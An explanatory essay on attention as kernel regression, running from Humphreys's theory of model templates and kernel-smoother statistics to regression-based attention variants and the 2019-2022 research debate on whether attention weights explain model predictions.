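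Transformers trained only for regression give a cleaner version of the result. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, a theoretical study of smooth functions on curved spaces, includes experiments in which the learned scores between the query and the examples in the prompt correlate highly with a Gaussian kernel. Nearby points have similar responses in that task, so learning closeness in the forester's sense helps a model predict. A language model's training has no such simple target. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that the kernel structure Han and colleagues found emerges implicitly, whereas models built to end in a kernel average have it by design.

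If the kernel account is right, it should predict how a model responds to changes in the prompt. It explains why examples similar to the new case help and why unrepresentative ones hurt. But reordering the observations doesn't change a kernel average unless the kernel depends on position, and the order of examples is known to affect language models. Changing the labels of heavily weighted examples should also change the prediction in proportion to their weights, since ∂ŷ/∂yᵢ = wᵢ, yet models can be robust to wrong labels. Han and colleagues leave both effects as open problems. Robustness to wrong labels is the bigger problem for the classical reading, because sensitivity to the labels is the part of that reading that follows most directly from the formula.

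## The view that only the mathematics carries over

All 448 heads in GPT-J compute a kernel average exactly, but it took an experiment to find the few whose weights could reproduce the model's labels. Someone who doubts the classical reading would expect this. They would say that when two formulas are identical, only what follows from the formula itself carries over. Any conclusion that depended on what the symbols stood for, such as trees and their heights, would need a new justification when the symbols stand for something else.

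Philosophers of science have defended this view in detail, because the same few equations appear in fields that seem to have little else in common. The view also suggests a way to settle particular cases, by checking whether an attention head has the properties used to prove each fact about kernel smoothers.

### Templates and the assumptions behind them

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such reusable equations templates, and argued in *Extending Ourselves* (2004) that science is coming to organise itself around them instead of around the traditional disciplines. His 2019 article, *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, discusses what justifies using a template in a new field. He defines a formal template as one with no interpretation beyond the mathematical. Scientists derive it from construction assumptions, and using it in a new field is justified only if those assumptions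 hold there. Resemblance to an earlier success may be a good reason to try a template, but it doesn't show that the template applies.

One of Humphreys's examples is a rule for how networks grow. The network starts with a few nodes, sparsely and randomly linked, and grows as new nodes join. Each new node links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the number of links that node already has. If three nodes have 6, 3 and 1 links, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Well-linked nodes therefore gain links fastest, and the number of links per node comes to follow a power law, with most nodes having few links and a few hubs having many.

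Derek de Solla Price applied an early version of this rule to journal articles in 1976, with articles as nodes and citations as links. The construction assumption then becomes the claim that scientists cite an article at a rate proportional to the citations it already has. Redner tested this claim in 2005 on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*, and it held for articles with up to a hundred citations. People often apply the same rule to the World Wide Web, but Humphreys says there is no conclusive evidence that the Web grew this way. A power law in the Web's links would not show that it did, since other processes also produce power laws.

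An attention head is an unusual case for this account because engineers built it to compute the kernel smoother formula, so nobody needs to check whether the formula fits. Whether the assumptions behind the formula also hold is an open question, and the answer depends on how one derives the formula.

The statistical derivation starts from the mean response at x,

m(x) = ∫ y p(x, y) dy / ∫ p(x, y) dy

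where p is the joint probability density of inputs and responses. The statistician doesn't know p, and estimates it by putting a small bump of probability on each observed pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). With K as the shape of the bumps in the x direction, and bumps centred on yᵢ in the other, the top integral becomes proportional to Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ and the bottom one to Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ). Their ratio is the Nadaraya-Watson formula. This derivation assumes that the data are a sample from some density and that m(x) is what we want to know.

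A different derivation needs neither assumption. It represents all the responses yᵢ by one vector u, chosen to minimise the total penalty Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)‖yᵢ − u‖². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the same weighted average. This works for any vectors with positive weights, wherever they came from.

An attention head automatically satisfies the assumptions of the least-squares derivation, but its design does not guarantee that it satisfies those of the statistical one. According to Humphreys, when a template follows from different assumptions in different fields, the fields share a representation but not necessarily an explanation. The Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey, for example, have two derivations. Vito Volterra derived them to explain why predatory fish had increased in the upper Adriatic while the First World War kept fishing down. Alfred Lotka derived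 them from general principles that covered both chemical reactions and living populations.

### Whether a way of thinking comes with the equations

Humphreys also makes a stronger claim, that all the empirical content of an application lies in the mapping from the template to the world. The same network template can be mapped to journal citations or to people's daily social contacts. The two applications make different predictions, and since they share a template, the difference must come from the mappings. Any content they have in common can't come from the template either, because the template on its own is pure mathematics and predicts nothing. If this is right, "how much an observation counts" is part of the mapping to trees and heights, not part of the formula that the smoother shares with attention.

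The argument is valid, but it assumes from the start that the template is pure mathematics. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023) reject that premise in *Model templates*. They argue that scientists transfer between fields both a mathematical structure and a general way of conceiving the systems it applies to.

Knuuttila and Loettgers's most persuasive case comes from physics. The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of tiny magnetic moments, each pointing up or down and influencing its neighbours. In a disordered magnet these influences conflict, and the system has a huge number of stable low-energy states. In 1982 John Hopfield used the same mathematics to model memory, with stable states storing patterns. In *Magnetized Memories* they say that physicists' idea of a cooperative phenomenon, in which many simple interactions produce collective behaviour, was as important to this transfer as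 the equations. They accept there that the network-growth rule fits Humphreys's account, because it originated in mathematics. In *Model templates* they argue that even scale-free networks, the kind this rule produces, come with a general picture of nodes, links and hubs that suggests where to use them.

Kernel smoothing seems to be a template of this richer kind. Anyone who recognises it in a transformer immediately thinks of observations, similarity and bandwidth, which helps to explain why the classical reading seems to come with the formula. But this only explains what people expect, and gives no reason to think they are right. In *Model Transfer in Science*, a survey of this debate, Herfeld points out that Humphreys thinks analogies can help people discover where a template might apply but cannot help justify its use. Knuuttila and Loettgers mostly explain why transfers happen and what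 guides them, so much of what they say is compatible with Humphreys's view of justification.

*Embedding and customizing templates in cross-disciplinary modeling* (2023), a *Synthese* article, goes further and says that the construction assumptions transfer with the equations by default. Its main case is the ecologist J. G. Skellam, who in 1951 used the mathematics of diffusion to describe how plants and animals spread. The equations assume random movement, which is doubtful for animals that look for better habitat. Skellam argued that most animals perceive only a small area compared with the distances they can travel, so their many purposeful moves add up to something very like random wandering. The assumption came with the equations, but Skellam still had to defend it with facts about animals, which supports the view that transferred assumptions need a new justification.

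Humphreys's earlier paper *Computational Models* (2002) is harder to reconcile with that view, because it concludes that computational models have an interpretation that cannot be removed. *Transfer and templates in scientific modeling* (Houkes and Zwart 2019) quotes him from that paper on "the inseparability of the template and its interpretation". His later definition of a formal template is incompatible with this inseparability, so he seems to have changed his position, or at least to now make separate claims about different kinds of template.

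Even so, the 2002 position does not support reading attention weights as kernel weights. Humphreys also held then that one template under two interpretations gives two different models, not one model reinterpreted. If the forester's smoother has its own interpretation, the attention head is a separate model and needs its own too.

Herfeld's survey includes evidence for both sides. According to work by Lin, some transfers can be justified only with knowledge gained in the earlier field. If so, Humphreys is wrong to say that a scientist need only know the new field. But researchers who applied game theory to experimental cancer biology could separate the concepts from the mathematics. Whether concepts carry over evidently varies from case to case. For attention, we can at least find out what the formula provides without them.

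### What the formula guarantees by itself

The table sorts the main facts about kernel smoothers by what they rest on.

| Fact about the smoother | What it rests on | Status for an attention head |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction stays within the range of the responses | Positive weights that add up to one | Holds for the value vectors |
| The prediction minimises a weighted squared error | The same | Holds |
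| A larger bandwidth evens out the weights | The form of the kernel | Holds, with temperature as the bandwidth |
| Sensitivity to a response equals its weight | Weights that do not depend on the responses | Holds for a value vector, with the weights fixed |
| The prediction converges to the true mean response | A suitable sample and a shrinking bandwidth | Needs a separate argument |
| There are known error rates and a best bandwidth | The same, plus smoothness | Needs a separate argument |
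| A heavily weighted observation is important | What the observations and the prediction are | Needs evidence about the model |

For vectors, staying within the range means that the output lies in the convex hull of the values, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With two values, this is the line segment between them. A head's average can therefore never be longer than its longest value vector. If every value vector has an entry between 2 and 5 in a given position, no attention weights can make the average 6 there, although later layers can rescale it.

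The squared-error property follows from the least-squares derivation, with αᵢ as the weights and vᵢ as the responses. It shows only that the output is the best single summary of the values under the given weights. It does not show that the weights are any good, since a weighted average of irrelevant vectors also minimises the weighted squared error from those vectors.

Temperature is the number that divides the scores before the softmax, and it is √d in the standard design. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 before this division.

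| Temperature | Weight for score 2 | Weight for score 1 | Weight for score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

At a very high temperature, attention returns the plain mean of the values, and at a very low one it returns the value whose key has the highest score. A kernel smoother also returns the plain mean when its bandwidth is very large, but when its bandwidth is very small it returns the value of the key nearest the query. The highest-scoring key and the nearest key can differ when keys have unequal lengths. In the earlier example of a short and a long key, attention moves all its weight to the long key as the temperature falls, even though the short key is identical to the query.

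### Guarantees that need a sample

Statisticians trust the smoother largely because of theorems about its error. Suppose that each response is yᵢ = m(xᵢ) + noise, where the pairs are independent draws from one population, the noise averages zero with variance s², and m is smooth. For a single input and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth h, the error at a point x away from the edge of the data has two parts:

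bias ≈ (h²/2) [m″(x) + 2m′(x)f′(x)/f(x)]

variance ≈ s² / (2√π · n h f(x))

Here f is the density of the inputs. The bias comes from averaging over neighbours whose true mean differs from m(x), which flattens peaks and fills in valleys, so it grows with the bandwidth. The variance comes from noise and falls as more observations enter the average. If the bandwidth h shrinks to zero slowly enough that nh still grows without limit, both vanish and the prediction converges to m(x), a property called consistency. The mean squared error falls fastest when h shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), and the error then falls in proportion to n^(−4/5).

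An attention head lacks nearly everything on this list. The words of a text are not independent draws, because each depends on those before it, and after the first layer the vectors are computed from one another. Dependence alone wouldn't rule out consistency, since statisticians have consistency theorems for time series in which the dependence fades with distance. But someone would have to show that such a theorem applies to the vectors inside a transformer.

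A more basic difficulty is that the head has no regression function to estimate, because its values are projections of the inputs rather than responses observed alongside them. One could define m(k) as the average value vector over all positions in all texts whose key is k, but training rewards the model for predicting the next token, not for bringing a head's output close to that average. The query doesn't fit the theory either, because a head computes queries and keys with different matrices, whereas the forester's new tree comes from the same population as the measured ones.

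Another difference is that the standard bandwidth, √d, stays the same however long the text is, whereas consistency requires a bandwidth that shrinks as data accumulate. With a fixed bandwidth, even an ideal smoother with unlimited data converges to a blurred version of m. Santos and colleagues note that several recent designs do adjust the effective bandwidth to the length of the sequence.

Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee could be very weak. With D inputs and n data points, the mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4+D)). For one input, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data. For a key of 64 numbers, the exponent is −1/17, so halving the error takes 131,072 times as much data. Keys that vary in only a few directions would improve on this, but one would have to show that the head in question has such keys.

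An attention head may still be very useful for reasons unrelated to estimating m. The theorems don't explain that usefulness, and an engineer can't use them to choose a bandwidth or kernel. A prompt of independently chosen, labeled examples is closer to the classical setting, and there it at least makes sense to ask about consistency.

### New attention rules from old regression methods

The mathematics may still be useful even if nothing else carries over. Houkes and Zwart distinguish two ways of using a borrowed mathematical template. In "conformist" transfer, researchers look for the same results in a system they think is similar, as when forecasters modelled ballpoint pens displacing fountain pens as if the two were competing species. In "creative" transfer, researchers use the same mathematics to get results that did not interest researchers in the original field. Reading attention weights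 as kernel weights is conformist. Two works from 2026 use regression theory more creatively, to design new attention rules.

Santos and colleagues start from kernels with compact support, which give zero weight to anything beyond a certain distance. Their main family is K(u) ∝ (1 − ‖u‖²/h²)ʳ, set to zero where ‖u‖ > h. They prove that, for keys and queries of unit length, each member corresponds to α-entmax, an alternative to softmax, with α = 1 + 1/r. The Epanechnikov kernel (r = 1) gives sparsemax, the biweight kernel (r = 2) gives 1.5-entmax, and as r grows without limit the family approaches the Gaussian kernel and softmax. For scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

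The derivation also shows that, with a fixed bandwidth, a query may have no key within range, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. The α-entmax rules avoid this by adjusting the bandwidth until the scores add up to one. Santos and colleagues add another rule, ReLUmax, which sets the cut-off relative to the best-matching key, so that at least one key always has nonzero weight.

They tested the rules in Memory Mosaics, a transformer-like architecture designed to perform kernel regression. It uses the same normalised vector as query and key, so the match with the Gaussian kernel is exact by design. In the RegBench benchmark, a model sees strings from an artificial language and has to infer the language's rules. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and, in the last two columns, the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones (lower is better).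 The example counts are training set sizes.

| Model and kernel | Accuracy, 1,000 examples | Accuracy, 40,000 examples | Distance, 1,000 examples | Distance, 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 54.5 | 95.5 | 62.6 | 13.9 |
| Memory Mosaics, Gaussian | 93.9 | 95.4 | 34.1 | 14.2 |
| Epanechnikov, fixed bandwidth | 84.3 | 93.3 | 43.6 | 18.6 |
| Epanechnikov, adaptive (sparsemax) | 94.2 | 95.4 | 32.5 | 14.0 |
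| Biweight, adaptive (1.5-entmax) | 93.8 | 95.5 | 33.0 | 13.8 |
| Equal weight on the 16 nearest keys | 84.6 | 86.4 | 41.1 | 26.4 |

The large gain with little data comes from the architecture, since the Gaussian version already has it. The choice among the better kernels makes very little difference. In classical theory, the Epanechnikov kernel minimises mean integrated squared error, and the Gaussian comes close behind it. We would not have predicted from this theorem that in Memory Mosaics the Epanechnikov kernel does clearly worse than the Gaussian with a fixed bandwidth and about equally well with an adaptive one.

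Compact kernels helped more when the test sequences were much longer than those in training. On a recall task at sixteen times the training length, the adaptive triweight kernel (r = 3) averaged 89 per cent exact answers and the biweight 75 per cent, against 68 per cent for a Gaussian restricted to the 32 nearest keys. No kernel was best on every task, and the same triweight rule scored only 7 per cent on sorting at four times the training length. On short children's stories, adaptive compact kernels beat softmax in models with one and eight layers, but with twelve layers nearly all the rules performed about the same. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

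Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cubit*, replace the smoother altogether. Their starting point is kernel ridge regression, which predicts

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ Y

where k(x) lists the kernel scores between the new input and the observations, the matrix K holds the scores between the observations themselves, Y contains the responses, and λ is a small positive number that limits overfitting. The inverse matrix takes account of redundancy among the observations, which the smoother ignores. Suppose trees A and B are the same age, tree C is a very different age, and the new tree has a similarity of 0.5 to each. The smoother gives each tree a third of the weight, so the age that happens to occur twice gets two thirds. With λ = 0.1, and similarities of 1 between A and B and 0 between either and C, kernel ridge regression gives A and B about 0.24 each and C about 0.45.

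These weights no longer add up to one, and in other cases some are negative, so the output can lie outside the convex hull of the values. Cubit still computes softmax weights from queries and keys, but it multiplies them by the inverse matrix and a learned rescaling before applying them to the values. The output's sensitivity to a value, meaning its derivative with respect to that value, is therefore an entry of that product rather than the softmax weight. Reading Cubit's softmax weights as shares would be wrong even for the output of a single head.

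Zheng and colleagues trained language models of 125 million parameters on scientific papers, books and web text, and compared their validation losses (lower is better).

| Text | Training length in tokens | Transformer | Cubit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 512 | 1.9003 | 1.8802 | 0.0201 |
| Scientific papers | 1,024 | 1.7210 | 1.7023 | 0.0187 |
| Books | 512 | 3.4514 | 3.4168 | 0.0346 |
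| Books | 1,024 | 3.2529 | 3.2204 | 0.0325 |
| Web text | 512 | 3.7443 | 3.7110 | 0.0333 |
| Web text | 1,024 | 3.4960 | 3.4597 | 0.0363 |

Cubit did better in every comparison. Without the learned rescaling, its loss on web text at 1,024 tokens was 3.4645, so most of the gain comes from the ridge regression. Zheng and colleagues say the advantage grows with sequence length. Their best evidence is web text at 8,192 tokens, where the difference reached 0.05 to 0.06. But the difference shrank slightly between 512 and 1,024 tokens on papers and books.

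On web text, the difference also shrank with model size, from 0.027 at 350 million parameters to 0.025 at 1.3 billion. In the largest model, Cubit raised the average score on seven standard benchmarks from 51.53 to 51.78, though the ordinary transformer still scored higher on three. Cubit looks like a real but modest improvement at these sizes, which are small for current language models.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that Cubit has a stronger mathematical foundation than the transformer, citing kernel ridge regression's faster convergence, explicit control of bias and variance, and robustness to noise. Those results concern estimating a function from a sample, so the same obstacles apply to them as to the guarantees for the smoother. They also require a single positive-definite kernel throughout. Zheng and colleagues find that requirement too restrictive in practice and use separate matrices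 for queries and keys in k(x), so Cubit is not strictly kernel ridge regression. In both projects, researchers used regression theory to find designs that might have been hard to think of otherwise, and the evidence that those designs work comes from training models.

### Importance

Neither project needed to assume that an attention weight shows how much a word matters. That claim is the furthest from the formula because it concerns what the symbols refer to. The statement that carries over to an attention head describes the effect of changing a value vector on the head's output. Applying it to a word and a prediction requires connecting the vector to the word and the output to the prediction.

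No theorem about attention weights alone can establish that a head is important, because the same weights are compatible with a large effect on the model's prediction and with none. In any trained transformer, we can pick a head in the last layer and set to zero the part of the output matrix that multiplies its output. The head's attention weights stay exactly the same and it still computes a kernel average, but that average can no longer affect the prediction.

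This argument shows that importance doesn't follow from the formula, but training might still produce transformers in which heavily weighted words usually matter most. Redner tested the network rule's assumption directly and found that scientists do cite articles roughly as it assumes, at least up to a hundred citations. The equivalent test for attention is to change the words or the weights and measure how the prediction changes.

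## Whether attention weights track what changes a prediction

Two groups of researchers ran that test independently in 2019, and a third soon disputed part of their conclusions. They worked mostly with text classifiers of a kind common before transformers. In these classifiers, as in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and a small output layer turns the average into a prediction.

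This attention layer is also an exact kernel smoother, with the hidden states as both keys and values. It is closer to the forester's problem than a transformer head is, because the average goes almost directly into the prediction. If the weights don't track what changes the prediction here, a long series of later layers can't be the reason.

### Weights, gradients and deleted words

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with the largest attention weights are the ones a prediction depends on. They measured dependence with the gradient and the leave-one-out effect. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when one word's input changes slightly. The leave-one-out effect is how much the prediction changes when they delete the word and rerun the whole model.

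They used Kendall's τ to compare each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight. τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings put 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order. The table gives average values for some of their tasks. Where it gives two figures, there is one for each class.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent network | Gradient, each word encoded separately | Leave-one-out, recurrent network |
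|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

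With a recurrent network, the attention weights correlate weakly with both measures, and barely at all on the hockey and baseball posts. The correlations are much higher in the middle column, where Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately.

The smoother's algebra explains much of this contrast. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. If each hidden state depends on only one word, the gradient for that word is its attention weight multiplied by a factor specific to the word, and deleting the word changes the average by exactly the amount given by the deletion formula. In a recurrent network, a word also affects the hidden states at other positions, so its influence depends on their weights as well as its own. Jain and Wallace suspected this, noting that the weights belong to hidden states but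 heat maps display them over words.

Kendall's τ could make attention look worse than it is, because a long text contains many irrelevant words whose order in any ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects. These two measures still agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either, except on one task (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention identifies the top few words correctly and goes wrong only further down the ranking.

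A later objection is that methods for explaining predictions often disagree among themselves. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), reports that Neely and colleagues compared attention with several of these methods and found only slight agreement between any of them. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be the criterion. This is a fair point about gradients, which describe only very small changes, but it has less force against leave-one-out, which records the model's actual output when a word is missing.

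### Different weights, same prediction

In their other experiments, which drew more notice and criticism, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. This median was often tiny, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the prediction almost the same, allowing the output probabilities to move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum.

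One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model put a large attention weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning it was almost certainly negative. When they moved most of the weight to "was", the score was still 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction, so neither set of weights should count as its explanation.

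The formula for the average helps to show what such a result means. If the weights change by Δαᵢ while the values stay fixed, the output changes by

Δz = Σᵢ Δαᵢ vᵢ

Both the old and the new weights add up to one, so the changes add up to zero, and we can subtract any fixed vector c from every value without affecting the sum:

Δz = Σᵢ Δαᵢ (vᵢ − c)

When the values are nearly alike, any weights give nearly the same average. If all the values lie within a distance r of a point c, changing the weights can't move the output by more than 2r.

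Alternative weights are even easier to find when a classifier has only two classes. Its prediction depends on the average only through one number, so new weights give exactly the same prediction if they add up to one and keep that number the same. The film reviews average 179 words, so these two constraints leave 177 independent directions in which the weights of a typical review can change without changing the prediction.

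The forester's smoother would fail this test too. Trees A and B were both 10 metres tall, with weights of 0.7 and 0.2, so swapping their weights leaves the prediction at 13 metres. But the original weights still correctly measure how sensitive the original prediction is to each tree's height. If tree A were 5 metres taller than recorded, the original prediction would rise by 3.5 metres, and the one with swapped weights by only 1 metre.

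The result for "waste" and "was" is therefore compatible with the exact identity, and even with the classical reading of a weight as a sensitivity. It shows that the model did not need those particular weights to reach that output, and that the hidden state at "was" must contain about as much evidence of a bad review as the one at "waste". But it counts against a common use of heat maps, which is to claim that a model called a review negative because of one highlighted word and would not have done so otherwise.

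Jain and Wallace found an exception when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes: shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot. They suggested that a few words in those records are very reliable signs of the disease. In terms of the formula, a few values differ sharply from the rest, so moving weight to or from them changes the output.

How much we can learn from an unchanged prediction depends on what the experimenter altered.

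| Change | What stays fixed | What an unchanged prediction shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reassign the weights | The hidden states | The prediction did not need those weights |
| Set one weight to zero and rescale the rest | The hidden states | The prediction did not need that hidden state |
| Delete a word and rerun the model | The trained parameters | The prediction did not need that word |
| Train a new model to use different weights | The task and the predictions to match | Training could have led to other weights |

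### Removing hidden states until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether the weights show which hidden states matter, regardless of which words those states describe. They set a weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to one, which is the same computation as dropping a tree from the forester's average.

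Serrano and Smith trained 24 models to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models averaged all the words of a text at once, while others averaged words into sentences and then sentences into a document. They tested only each model's last attention layer.

When Serrano and Smith removed one item at a time, the item with the largest weight nearly always affected the output probabilities more than a randomly chosen one, and most exceptions were near-ties in weight. But even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the models that averaged sentences through a recurrent network, 84 to 90 per cent of texts kept their classification whichever of the two sentences was removed. For another 8 to 12 per cent, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the classification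 and removing the random one did not. These models typically averaged ten or fewer sentences, so one would expect removing the top one to change the classification more often. Serrano and Smith's partial explanation is that a text often repeats the same evidence. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

They then removed items in order until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals, because it puts the items that support the decision first. They compared rankings by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight, along with a random order.

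Ranking hidden states by attention often did better than the random order but clearly worse than ranking them by gradient. In each of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking changed the decision by removing fewer hidden states outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on more than half of all texts. Some models kept their original decision until most of the hidden states were removed. As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention did much better when no encoder mixed the words together. In those models, the attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking or better, and decisions changed after far fewer removals.

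The forester's deletion formula predicts that the weight alone should be a poor guide. Let L be the score for the model's decision, gᵢ its gradient with respect to weight i, and ḡ the average of these gradients, weighted by attention. To first order, removing item i and rescaling the other weights lowers L by

αᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ) / (1 − αᵢ)

This is the formula for removing a tree, with gᵢ in place of the tree's height and ḡ in place of the prediction. The gradient gᵢ equals ∇L · vᵢ, so it includes information about the value that the weight lacks. The product of weight and gradient is close to the full formula, and it was usually the best of the four rankings. In all 24 models, removing its top item changed the decision more often than removing attention's top item. The gradient alone was worse than attention at picking a single item in 14 of the 24 models, though it was better at finding sets of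 items.

Serrano and Smith's results are roughly what we should expect from a kernel smoother whose responses vary. They are still evidence against reading importance directly from a heat map, which shows αᵢ but not gᵢ. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. They warned that tasks with many possible outputs, such as translation, would need a different test because almost any change could alter the output. They also warned that other kinds of attention, including the transformer's, might behave differently.

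### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to their experiments with altered weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new ones separately for each text, so no actual model produces the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had conceded that such weights might be unlikely under the model's attention parameters.

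Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They trained versions that gave every hidden state the same weight, and compared the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on the positive class, with a maximum of 1).

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
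| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They dropped the last two tasks from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The hockey and baseball posts had produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments, so that result is weak evidence about models that make real use of attention. But the learned weights clearly help on the diabetes and anaemia tasks, where the correlations are still only about 0.4.

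Next they retrained each model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights changed surprisingly little on the sentences from film reviews, but varied a lot between runs for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's very different weights are less remarkable for those patients, because ordinary retraining also produces very different weights.

For a fairer version of the search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text, the training minimised

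TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new model and b the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. This is much harder than Jain and Wallace's search, since one set of parameters has to work for every text.

Their success varied by dataset. On whole film reviews, one model reached an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original's. On the sentences, the weights could change almost without limit without worsening the predictions. On diabetes, however, a divergence of 0.646 lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated, but confirmed that models with very different weights and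 nearly the same predictions exist for some tasks.

Such a model has new hidden states as well as new weights, so Σ Δαᵢ vᵢ no longer describes the difference between it and the original. Each model's weights could still correctly describe how that model works. Two foresters who use different kernels may predict the same height for a tree, and each one's weights are the exact sensitivities of that forester's own prediction. The trained models therefore show that predictions do not determine the weights, but they do not show whether a given model's weights are faithful to it.

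In their last experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights would be useful to another model. They built a simple classifier that processes each word separately and averaged its outputs using weights taken from elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
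| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned itself. The weights from the model trained to be different did much worse, except on anaemia, where they differed less from the original. This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on words that are informative about the task. It is weaker evidence about the original model's predictions, since a word can be informative for a second classifier even if the original model didn't rely on it.

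Wiegreffe and Pinter also disputed what the word "explanation" should mean. They wrote that attention scores provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation". If an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, finding a second one does not refute the first. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this reply. They thought the model should highlight all plausible explanations, though they allowed that others might be satisfied with one that is sufficient.

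The classical reading doesn't require exclusivity, as the forester's swapped weights show, so Wiegreffe and Pinter are right on that point. But it has to be more than plausible, because it specifies how much each observation counts. Defending attention as one plausible account among several gives up that claim. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the alternative weights should be a warning to people who want a single faithful account of how a model links its inputs to its output.

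### Whether the weight gets the sign right

An attention weight is never negative, even though an input item can make a prediction less likely. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined how often this misleads people who take a large weight as a sign that an item supports the prediction. They removed the item with the largest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence should fall if the item supported the answer, so they counted a rise as a violation.

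They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets. They used recurrent and convolutional networks for text, and four models, two of them transformers, for questions about images. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and for two versions that add gradient information.

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
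| Attention weight × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On images, the region with the largest attention weight was evidence against the model's answer in two cases out of five. In one text example, the model predicts that a Yelp review is negative. The review complains of "horrible garbage" but also praises "good service". The attention weights are all positive, so they can't show that the praise counts against the prediction.

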